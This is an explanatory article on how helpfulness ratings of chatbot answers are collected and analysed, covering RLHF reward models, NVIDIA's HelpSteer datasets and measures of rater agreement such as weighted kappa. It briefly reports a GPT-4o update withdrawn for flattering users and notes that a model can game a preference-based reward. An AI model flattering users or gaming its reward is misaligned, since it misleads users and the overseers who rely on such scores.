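# Helpfulness ratings of chatbot answers: how they work, how valid they are, and their limits in education

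## What is a helpfulness rating, and what is it used for?

A helpfulness rating is a score, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, that a person gives a chatbot's answer for how helpful it is. Companies and researchers use these scores to compare AI assistants, train them and decide which version to release. The rater may be the user, a paid annotator or an expert in the subject. Most raters judge an answer soon after reading it, before anyone knows its effects. This matters in education because a teacher wants to know what the student will be able to do next week without the chatbot.

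A student works out 3(x − 2) = 12, gets x = 14/3, and asks a chatbot why this is wrong. The chatbot produces two answers. One explains that the 3 multiplies the 2 as well as the x, then writes out the steps to reach x = 6. The other only asks the student what the 3 does to each term inside the bracket. The student rates the worked solution 5 for helpfulness and the guiding question 3. Both scores are honest, but a maths teacher might well have reversed them.

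### Three ways of asking

The student's 5 and 3 are scores for single answers on what researchers call a Likert-type scale, a short row of ordered options. Sometimes the score covers a whole conversation. Participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the statement "Overall, I found the AI chatbot to be helpful". The adolescents in *I am here for you* (2025) chose from five options running from "not helpful" to "helpful".

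In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The human study in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared whole dialogues this way. Annotators read 175 pairs and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same", which they chose in 22% of ratings. Their instructions were to weigh helpfulness, tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit to the user's style, and to ignore whether the system had completed the task, so a system could be rated more satisfying even if it had failed the task.

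A rater who compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. But a comparison records less information than scores do, since a pair that would have scored 5 and 4 gets the same verdict as a pair that would have scored 2 and 1. Comparisons also take more work. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a collection of rated answers from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses single scores partly because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. If every pair is compared, four answers to a prompt need six comparisons instead of four scores, and eight answers need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

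A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the crudest form of helpfulness rating and the easiest to collect. Real users give it while asking the chatbot their own questions. But it doesn't show why they chose it, and it leaves out users who press neither button.

### Comparing, releasing and training

To compare assistants, researchers give them the same prompts and count how often people prefer each one's answers. Wang and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank three models' answers by helpfulness, with the answers in random order and the models unnamed. They used the rankings to calculate how often each model beat each of the others, and to give each model an Elo score, a single number based on wins and losses that is borrowed from chess. The public website LMArena does something similar with visitors' votes.

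Companies use the same kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model. Before xAI launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it quietly sent a growing share of live traffic to early builds. Users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time (50% would mean no preference), according to The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.1 Rolls Out to All Users*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar test for ChatGPT. A small number of users try a candidate version, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such signals can mislead. OpenAI launched its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly because of them, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users.

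Helpfulness ratings have their widest consequences in training, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate or compare a large number of answers. A separate model, called the reward model, then learns to predict those judgements from the text alone. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times without a person reading each answer.

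The traditional reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If r_A is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if r_A is higher by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the numbers so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

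Many developers now prefer a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on one of NVIDIA's open models, cites several studies in which such reward models did better on unfamiliar material than Bradley–Terry models. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate answers, analyses the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

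In either design, the assistant learns from a prediction of what raters would think. If most raters resemble the student with the equation, the reward model will learn to score worked solutions highly, and the assistant will give them more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training depends on who the raters were and what they were judging.

### From satisfaction surveys to training data

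People rated dialogue systems long before chatbots could discuss school subjects such as algebra. PARADISE (1997), an influential early framework for evaluating spoken systems, treated user satisfaction as the goal and aimed to keep down things like the length of a conversation. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies published up to 2021, most of them on systems built for a specific job such as customer service. Surveys and ratings were by far the most common method, appearing in 81 of the studies, and satisfaction was the quality that researchers measured most often. The studies evaluated 109 different qualities, often without defining them, and sometimes used the same name for different things.

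In that older work, researchers used ratings to evaluate finished systems. The public datasets of 2022 and 2023 provided ratings for building new ones. HH-RLHF, released in 2022, contains pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. For Open Assistant, released in 2023, volunteers also scored answers for quality, creativity and humour on five-point scales.

Wang and colleagues thought developers had largely stopped asking what makes an answer helpful and had settled for whatever raters preferred. They saw a risk that a model would learn to write long answers simply because raters tended to favour length. To address this, they had about 200 trained annotators in the United States score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer3, a later collection in the same series, was used with public votes from LMArena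 to train the reward models for *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

Reports that laboratories published in 2026 give human preference a narrower role. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable results, and RLHF comes afterwards to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon recipe with eight training stages, the last of which is RLHF, reserved for open-ended quality that no strict test can verify. They put it last because they consider a preference score the easiest reward to game, since the model can find ways to raise it without getting better. The stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. They collected no new human annotations for any of this.

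Other developers still pay for new judgements. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports collecting new preference data for a model trained mainly by RLHF to be good at chat, and averaging scores on separate criteria instead of using a single overall score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", among other tasks. However, its capabilities chapter consists mostly of benchmarks in coding, search, science and professional work.

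OpenAI made a similar choice when it updated ChatGPT in August 2026. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) supports its claim of better answers by reporting that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual mistake were 68% less common than with an earlier model. When companies want to convince outsiders that a model has improved, they now tend to cite its accuracy or the tasks it completed. But companies choose what to publish, so these examples don't prove that user ratings carry less weight in private.

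### What "helpful" can mean

Helpfulness ratings are hard to interpret partly because "helpful" has several meanings, and a rater has only one number to express them all. A rater may call an answer helpful because it was pleasant to receive, because it was correct, or because it moved the task along. The word can also mean good for the person in the long run, which a rater can only guess at. In the equation case, the worked solution does well in the first three senses. The guiding question also contains no mistakes, but it leaves tonight's homework unfinished and may annoy the student. It could still be the better answer for someone with an exam in a month.

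Developers and researchers often treat the different meanings of "helpful" separately. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them as separate items among the considerations for choosing training signals. Participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* rated their enjoyment and the chatbot's helpfulness separately. They also answered a question about whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested a friendly and a direct version of a chatbot called NAVI. Users rated the statement "NAVI helped me solve the task effectively", and the researchers also measured task performance.

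They had good reason to collect both, because people can like a system that serves them badly. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an old experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two measures rise and fall together. A value of 1 means they move perfectly in step, 0 means there is no such pattern, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness correlates at 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity, so the annotators mostly called an answer helpful when they also thought it correct. They had training and written guidelines. Because they scored every quality of each answer, a good or bad overall impression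 may have affected several scores at once and raised the 0.85 figure.

The link is looser when lay readers judge advice. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), lay readers rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 3, while the researchers scored how well each response served the asker's goal. The correlation was 0.42, which the researchers reasonably take as a sign that their scoring captures something ordinary readers care about. But 0.42 squared is about 0.18, so the readers' ranking of the responses accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the researchers' ranking. Many responses must have seemed more or less helpful to readers than their goal scores would suggest.

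### Terms for weighing the evidence

Reliability is the extent to which repeated ratings of the same answer give the same result. If the student came back ten minutes later and gave the guiding question a 5 instead of a 3, the rating would be unreliable. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed their ratings when asked again after a short interval. Reliability can also mean agreement between different raters.

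Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure, so the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. Suppose every student in a class gives the worked solution a 5, and does so again the next day. Those ratings are perfectly reliable, and they are good evidence that students like worked solutions, but on their own they are no evidence that students learn from them.

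Researchers therefore check reliability and validity separately. *Mind the Style* used an existing questionnaire on satisfaction with a conversation. In the original tests, people's scores on one half of the questions closely matched their scores on the other half, with coefficients of about 0.90 to 0.97, which is evidence of reliability. The evidence for validity was a correlation of 0.64 to 0.87 with a different measure of satisfaction, in which people point to a happy or unhappy face. But those figures are for the original questionnaire, which asked about an "other person". *Mind the Style* replaced that phrase with NAVI's name.

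A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer average 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Researchers also express the size of an effect in standard deviations, so that they can compare results from different scales. If a new assistant raised the HelpSteer average by 0.2 points, the effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, an effect of that size is a gain of 3 marks. If marks follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 58th percentile.

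In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the thing being tested. A school might draw lots to give half its students a chatbot for a term, then have all of them sit the same exam without the chatbot. Because the draw makes the two groups alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, a difference in marks larger than luck would explain is due to the chatbot. Companies often run such trials, called A/B tests, giving one group of users a new version of the assistant and another group the old one. They usually record what users click, prefer or come back to, rather than exam marks.

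## How is a helpfulness scale built, and what do its numbers mean?

The student who gave the worked solution a 5 decided alone what a 5 means. Paid raters usually follow written instructions, and their scores are hard to interpret without those instructions. Most developers disclose little about the instructions they use, but *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents detailed rating guidelines for the successor to NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. The models that wrote the answers are long out of date, but the guidelines let readers follow a score from the rater to the finished dataset.

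### How HelpSteer2 collected its scores

NVIDIA recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Each rater saw a prompt and two answers, which usually came from two different AI models. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Raters first decided whether to skip the prompt, for example because it contained personal information or needed programming skills. If they kept it, they scored the first answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, marked it safe or unsafe, and then did the same for the second answer.

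Every point on each scale came with a description. These are the ones for helpfulness and correctness, in shortened form:

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the request | Fully accurate, nothing necessary missing, task completely done |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, some room for improvement | Mostly accurate, a little missing, nothing misleading |
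| 2 | Partially helpful, misses the overall goal in some way | A mix of correct and incorrect information |
| 1 | Borderline unhelpful, but usable in a small way | Mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Completely wrong, or task not attempted |

Raters scored the two answers one after the other because the researchers wanted a much better answer to get a much higher score. This makes the scores partly comparative. The same answer might get a 4 when paired with a poor answer and a 3 when paired with an excellent one.

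At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three scores closest together. For example, if the first three raters gave 4, 4 and 1 and the extra two gave 3 and 0, the researchers kept 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.67. If even the closest three differed by more than 2, the researchers dropped the prompt, which removed about 10% of the samples. This and the other quality checks removed about half of all annotations.

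This filtering made the remaining scores agree much more closely, but it can remove unusual but sound opinions along with careless ratings. In the example, the 1 and the 0 might have come from two maths teachers who thought the answer gave too much away, and the average would not include their scores.

About 29% of the prompts were conversations with several turns. Raters judged only the last answer, given what came before. They could assume that the conversation would continue, and under the guidelines a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. So a rater could give a good score to the guiding question about 3(x − 2) = 12. But the student had asked why the answer was wrong, and the guiding question doesn't explain that. The guidelines included no instruction to consider what the user would later be able to do alone.

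### Were helpfulness and correctness separate measurements?

In the finished data, helpfulness correlates at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. The low correlation with verbosity suggests that raters didn't reward wordiness. The correlation with coherence is harder to interpret because the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. If nearly every answer is coherent, coherence can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness.

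The correlation of 0.94 is so high that the two scores may largely measure the same thing. The correctness scores account for about 89% of the variance in the helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues think that once almost all answers are coherent, factual accuracy determines which ones are helpful. That is plausible, but the procedure would probably have produced a high correlation anyway. As with the first HelpSteer, the same person gave both scores. The guidelines described helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", which naturally includes correctness. Correctness in turn included completeness, which is close to whether the user got what they wanted. A rater who felt that the guiding question left out the explanation could have lowered both scores for that omission, even though the question contains no mistake.

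An example in the guidelines shows how an answer's correctness and helpfulness scores can differ. A prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for both qualities. A full sentence saying the same thing also gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted one word. In HelpSteer2, the same raters scored both qualities, mostly on ordinary chatbot answers. To find out how often the two qualities differ, researchers could have different people score each one, or write answers that are accurate but useless.

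A later experiment suggests that the four scores besides helpfulness added little, at least for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. On a standard test of picking the better of two answers, the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% and the five-score model 92.4%.

### What HelpSteer3 changed

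For *HelpSteer3*, released in 2025, NVIDIA replaced the five scores with written comments. Raters wrote two to ten sentences about each answer and had to begin by calling it not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so each comment still included a rating on a five-point helpfulness scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted comments because a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is, which matters when an answer is thousands of words long. Other workers then used the comments to rewrite the answers. NVIDIA trained one model on the comments to criticise answers, and another on the rewrites to improve them.

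NVIDIA also collected comparisons of the same answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could mark neither response as valid, but couldn't declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had introduced this format, leaving out ties to stop raters from avoiding a choice. For HelpSteer3, the team also recruited specialists, since people now bring chatbots problems that a general rater can't check. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

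These comparisons depend less on personal taste than the word "preference" suggests. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, on which the later ones build, put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If only one answer was correct, the rater had to choose "much better" for it. If the answers were otherwise equal, the shorter one ranked higher. By these rules the worked solution would probably rank above the guiding question, because the student asked for an explanation and only the worked solution gives one.

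### Choosing the points, the labels and the thing to rate

A scale with few points hides differences. A rater might notice small differences between answers but have to round each judgement up to a whole number from 1 to 5. If one assistant writes two answers worth 3.1 each, the rater gives both a 4. If another writes answers worth 3.9 and 3.0, the rater gives them a 4 and a 3. The second assistant is better on average (3.45 against 3.1), but its average rating is lower (3.5 against 4). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that rounding can reverse a preference in this way when two systems are close. They recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100.

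In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used yes-or-no judgements instead of a rating scale. They argue that raters have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4, and that a yes-or-no question about one named quality leaves less room for such differences. They used a language model to turn HelpSteer3's comments into judgements such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". They left out helpfulness because raters had used that word for an answer's overall quality. They also discarded the 13.8% of judgements that came out as "partially", so the method works best for qualities that an answer either has or lacks. Many hints to students would be hard to classify this way, because a good hint deliberately explains only part of the problem.

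Labels on every point, like HelpSteer2's, help raters use a scale in the same way. Without them, one rater on a 100-point scale might stay between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that for averages across raters to be meaningful, raters must not only share a scale but also agree on what the best and worst answers would be. In translation, researchers can show every rater a perfect version and a wrong one. This is much harder for an explanation of algebra, which can be good in many ways.

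Scoring each quality separately can show what is wrong with an answer, if raters can judge each one independently. A single overall score is quicker to give, but each rater has to decide how much accuracy, tone and length should count.

The last choice is whether to rate an answer, a conversation or the whole system. Ratings of single answers show where a conversation went wrong. But a guiding question that looks unhelpful by itself may lead the student to the solution three turns later, and only someone who judges the whole conversation can credit it. To compare whole systems, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask raters to read examples from two systems and estimate how likely they would be to prefer one system's output. They tested this on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Based on the models' sizes and earlier research, they expected a sound method to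 produce five results. Their method produced all five, while averages of five-point ratings produced only two. The comparison depends on those expectations being right.

### Why an average can mislead

Helpfulness scores are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that people may readily give a 4 rather than a 3 but keep 5 for something exceptional.

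An average treats all the steps as equal. Suppose three answers from system A score 4, 4 and 4, and three from system B score 5, 5 and 2. Both systems average 4.0. Compared with A, B has gained the step from 4 to 5 twice, and has lost the steps from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 once each. Which system is better depends on what those steps are worth:

| Assumption | Worth of a 2, 3, 4 and 5 | A's average | B's average |
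|---|---|---|---|
| All steps are equal | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The step from 4 to 5 counts double | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| The step from 2 to 3 counts double | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The six scores fit all three assumptions equally well. A teacher might choose the last assumption if a 2 means that a student leaves with a new misconception. Researchers should at least report how many answers got each score, because B's bad answer doesn't show in the average of 4.0.

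Many researchers average anyway. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordered ratings assumed equal steps. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers made the same assumption. It also cites evidence that the assumption makes real differences harder to detect. Some statisticians defend averaging when a score adds up responses to several related questions, but there is much less support for it when the score comes from a single question, such as how helpful a chatbot's answer was.

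Ordinal models avoid the assumption. The best known are ordered probit and ordered logit, also called cumulative link models. In these models, a rater's impression of an answer varies continuously, and cutpoints, which can be any distance apart, divide the range of impressions into scores. In an example from Syiem and Velloso, 10% of scores are 1 and 15% are 2. If impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cutpoint between 1 and 2 is −1.28, because 10% of the curve is below that point. The cutpoint between 2 and 3 is −0.67, with 25% of the curve below it. If a new version of the assistant then raised every impression by 0.5, the share of 1s would fall to about 4% and the share of 2s to about 8%. In practice, the researcher starts with the scores for both versions, and software finds the cutpoints and the shift that fit them best.

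A related method, the many-facet Rasch model, also adjusts for differences between raters and prompts. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for chatbot scores. The chance of a high score rises with the system's quality and falls with the prompt's difficulty and the rater's severity, which is the tendency to score low whatever the answer. If severity goes up by one unit, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall by a factor of about 2.7. Because the model accounts for severity, an assistant need not rank lower just because its raters were strict. The model assumes that all the scores reflect one underlying quality, which is a strong assumption because "helpful" has many meanings.

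### What pairwise comparisons gain and lose

HelpSteer2's raters both scored and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could check one method against the other. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which means they could see differences that the five-point scale could not record.

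Comparison isn't always more reliable than scoring, however. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people ranked automatic summaries and also scored them on a Likert-type scale. The two methods put the systems in compatible orders. Ranking was more reliable for judging coherence but not repetition.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. It can also be used in reverse to calculate the difference, which is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Suppose assistant A beats assistant B in 75 comparisons out of 100. Their scores then differ by ln(75/25), or 1.10. If B beats C in 60 out of 100, their scores differ by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Setting C's score at 0 puts B at 0.41 and A at about 1.50. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 1 / (1 + e^(−1.50)) of the time, or about 82%.

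Adding 10 to all three scores would change none of these predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Raters therefore don't need to agree on a zero point, but the scores don't show how helpful an assistant is in absolute terms. A could score 1.50 as the best of three excellent assistants or the best of three useless ones. Scores from a reward model that learns from comparisons have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues note that a score of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

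The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. NVIDIA offered the option "Neither response is valid" so that raters would not have to choose between two wrong answers like these. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team removed every pair that any rater had marked this way. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns which answer is better, but its training data has no examples of two answers that both fail.

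Win rates can also hide rare but serious failures, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn. A tutor might give slightly better answers than a rival nine times out of ten, but teach the student a false rule the tenth time. It would win 90% of comparisons and lead by 2.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, yet a school might still be right to reject it.

Asking raters how much better one answer is than another recovers some of the lost information. When Wang and colleagues gave strong preferences more weight in training a Bradley–Terry reward model, its accuracy on the standard test rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. A model trained on helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0%, so neither format had a clear advantage once training used preference strength. Katoch and colleagues combine the two formats in one statistical model, in which the scores help to anchor the comparisons. They tested it on AI judgements, so it still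 needs a trial with human raters.

### Counting what the chatbot does

Raters give an opinion about quality when they score or compare answers. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) instead had raters record specific things a chatbot did. Its method, ABC-Eval, lists 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said, getting a fact wrong or responding suitably to an emotion. For every chatbot turn, the rater marks whether each behaviour is present. The results are rates, such as the percentage of turns in which the chatbot contradicted itself.

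The researchers compared this method with the usual ones on 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between undergraduates and four chatbots. Paid raters who had not taken part in the conversations counted the behaviours. Raters also scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, for each turn and for each whole conversation, and compared pairs of conversations on the same qualities. Two raters agreed more closely on most of the behaviours than on most of the scores and comparisons.

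Some of the counts also distinguished between the chatbots better than ratings of overall quality did. There were four chatbots, which make six pairs. With equal numbers of conversations, the rate of factual errors showed a statistically significant difference in all six pairs, and the rate of self-contradiction in five. Scores for the overall quality of each turn showed a significant difference in four pairs. Scores for the overall quality of whole conversations showed one in only a single pair, and so did direct comparisons of overall quality. But the rate of ignoring the user showed a significant difference in only two pairs.

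Raters needed a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to count the behaviours on the final list, compared with 19.9 minutes to score every turn, 4.4 minutes to make comparisons and 2.8 minutes to score the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues therefore still consider a whole-conversation score a good, quick measure of overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour counts to find particular weaknesses. The list would need revising for current assistants, because the researchers chose their chatbots in 2021, and those systems violated common sense in roughly 15% to 20% of their responses.

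To decide which behaviours matter, the researchers checked how well each one predicted the quality ratings given by the undergraduates who had held the conversations. Lapses of common sense and failures of empathy predicted those ratings well, while the use of factual knowledge predicted them poorly. This is a reasonable test for a chatbot meant for casual conversation, but it could pick out the wrong behaviours for a tutor, because a student who is given the answer might rate the tutor higher and then do worse in the exam.

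## How far do raters agree, and what does their agreement show?

Two people who follow the same guidelines often give the same chatbot answer different scores. Some of this difference would remain even if they held identical views, because people don't always give the same score when they rate an answer again. According to Elangovan and colleagues, people are most consistent about things they consider very good or very bad. Someone who gave a 5 will probably give it again, but someone who gave a 3 may give a 2 or a 4 the next time.

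### Weighted kappa

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give the same score. But this treats a 5 against a 4 as no better than a 5 against a 1, and it includes matches that would happen by luck. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares each difference so that large ones count much more, and then compares the result with chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

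Suppose two raters score ten answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They give the same score to five of the ten answers, so exact agreement is 50%. The squared differences add up to 5, an average of 0.5 per answer. The average expected by chance is 1.66, calculated by pairing each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten, whichever answers they belong to. Kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.66, or about 0.70.

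A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, 0 means they agree no more than they would if their scores were shuffled, and a negative value means they agree less than that. Many researchers treat 0.6 to 0.8 as good enough, but this is only a convention.

When raters score only a few answers, one large disagreement can change kappa greatly. If B had given answer 8 a 5 instead of a 2, exact agreement would fall from 50% to 40%, but kappa would fall from 0.70 to 0.01. Small studies should therefore report a margin of error. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored how well chatbots' emotional-support answers helped people see their situation differently. Their kappa was 0.69, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.85, or from weak to excellent agreement.

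### When nearly every answer gets a 5

Suppose two raters score the same ten answers. Each gives nine 5s and one 4, but they give the 4 to different answers. They agree on eight of the ten answers, and their average squared disagreement is 0.2. Pairing each of one rater's scores with each of the other's gives 100 pairs, of which 18 contain a 4 and a 5, so the average squared disagreement expected by chance is 0.18. Kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.18, or about −0.11.

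This is called a ceiling effect, because the scores are bunched at the top of the scale. Both figures are correct because the raters agree that all ten answers are good but don't agree at all about which one is slightly worse. The 80% could reassure a school that only wants to know whether a tutor's answers are acceptable, but a developer who wants to train a model on the better answers would learn nothing from these scores.

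Real data show the same pattern. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles, on scales from 1 to 7. For factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, kappa was 0.31. Most raters gave many 7s and few low scores. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the points on the scale apart.

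In HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's collection of rated answers, the final kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence. Coherence scores were mostly close to the maximum, with about half the standard deviation of helpfulness scores. Chance would therefore produce only about a quarter as much squared disagreement for coherence as for helpfulness, so small differences between raters lower kappa a lot. For the same reason, a researcher can raise kappa by adding some terrible answers that everyone will mark down, without improving the raters.

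### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

Wang and colleagues measured weighted kappa at three stages of the HelpSteer2 project:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

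The published figures don't show how much of the rise in agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 came from clearer instructions. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines, for example on how to rate helpfulness when the request itself is unclear, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But over the same period the contractor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and the team kept only the three closest of up to five scores. Those two steps raise agreement even if raters understand the guidelines no better.

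The final filter, which dropped the prompts that still divided raters, raised kappa to 0.791. By then the project had discarded about half of its annotations. The filter used only helpfulness ratings, yet agreement on correctness rose almost as much. This is further evidence that raters treated the two qualities as nearly the same.

NVIDIA's later work on preferences shows that removing conflicting judgements can raise measured agreement without any rater changing an opinion or reading a new instruction. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues started with a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest judgements for each pair of answers and dropped the pairs on which even those were far apart. Also dropping the pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. The kappa of 0.890 that they report for HelpSteer3-Preference also comes from data with the outlying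 judgements removed.

Filtering can even produce agreement where there is none. If two raters pick scores from 0 to 4 at random, their kappa over many answers will be about 0. Dropping every answer on which they differ by more than 2 points removes about 24% of the answers and raises kappa to 0.50.

HelpSteer2's raters reached an agreement of 0.465 before filtering, so they were not guessing. Filtered data may also be better for training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, compared with 66.1% for one built from the same base model and trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. However, the two collections also differed in other ways, including which models wrote the answers. The agreement of 0.791 describes only the scores kept after filtering, so two new raters judging a new answer would probably agree at a level closer to 0.465.

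### Groups that agree among themselves

Clearer instructions can raise agreement without discarding any data. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether an image contains a dog. Raters may disagree until someone decides whether a wolf or a partly visible dog counts. But another team could make the opposite decision and reach equally high agreement.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens when people rate chatbots. Six pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions and then wrote its own guidelines. The two members scored 50 replies separately, then met for half an hour to discuss their disagreements. Two pairs rescored the same 50 replies after each meeting until their average kappa reached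 0.7, then did the same with 50 new replies. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after every meeting, and none of them reached 0.7. The study calculated kappa with linear weights, which penalise large differences less heavily than quadratic weights do.

Groups 1 and 2 both succeeded, but with different rules. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 judged it by length and correctness. For humanlikeness, Group 1 told raters to ignore whether the reply was appropriate, while Group 2 considered grammatical mistakes. Raters agreed more within their own group than across groups on all three qualities. The two groups came closest on the third, appropriateness, although they had never spoken to each other. People seem to share an idea of what makes a reply appropriate, but not of what makes it informative.

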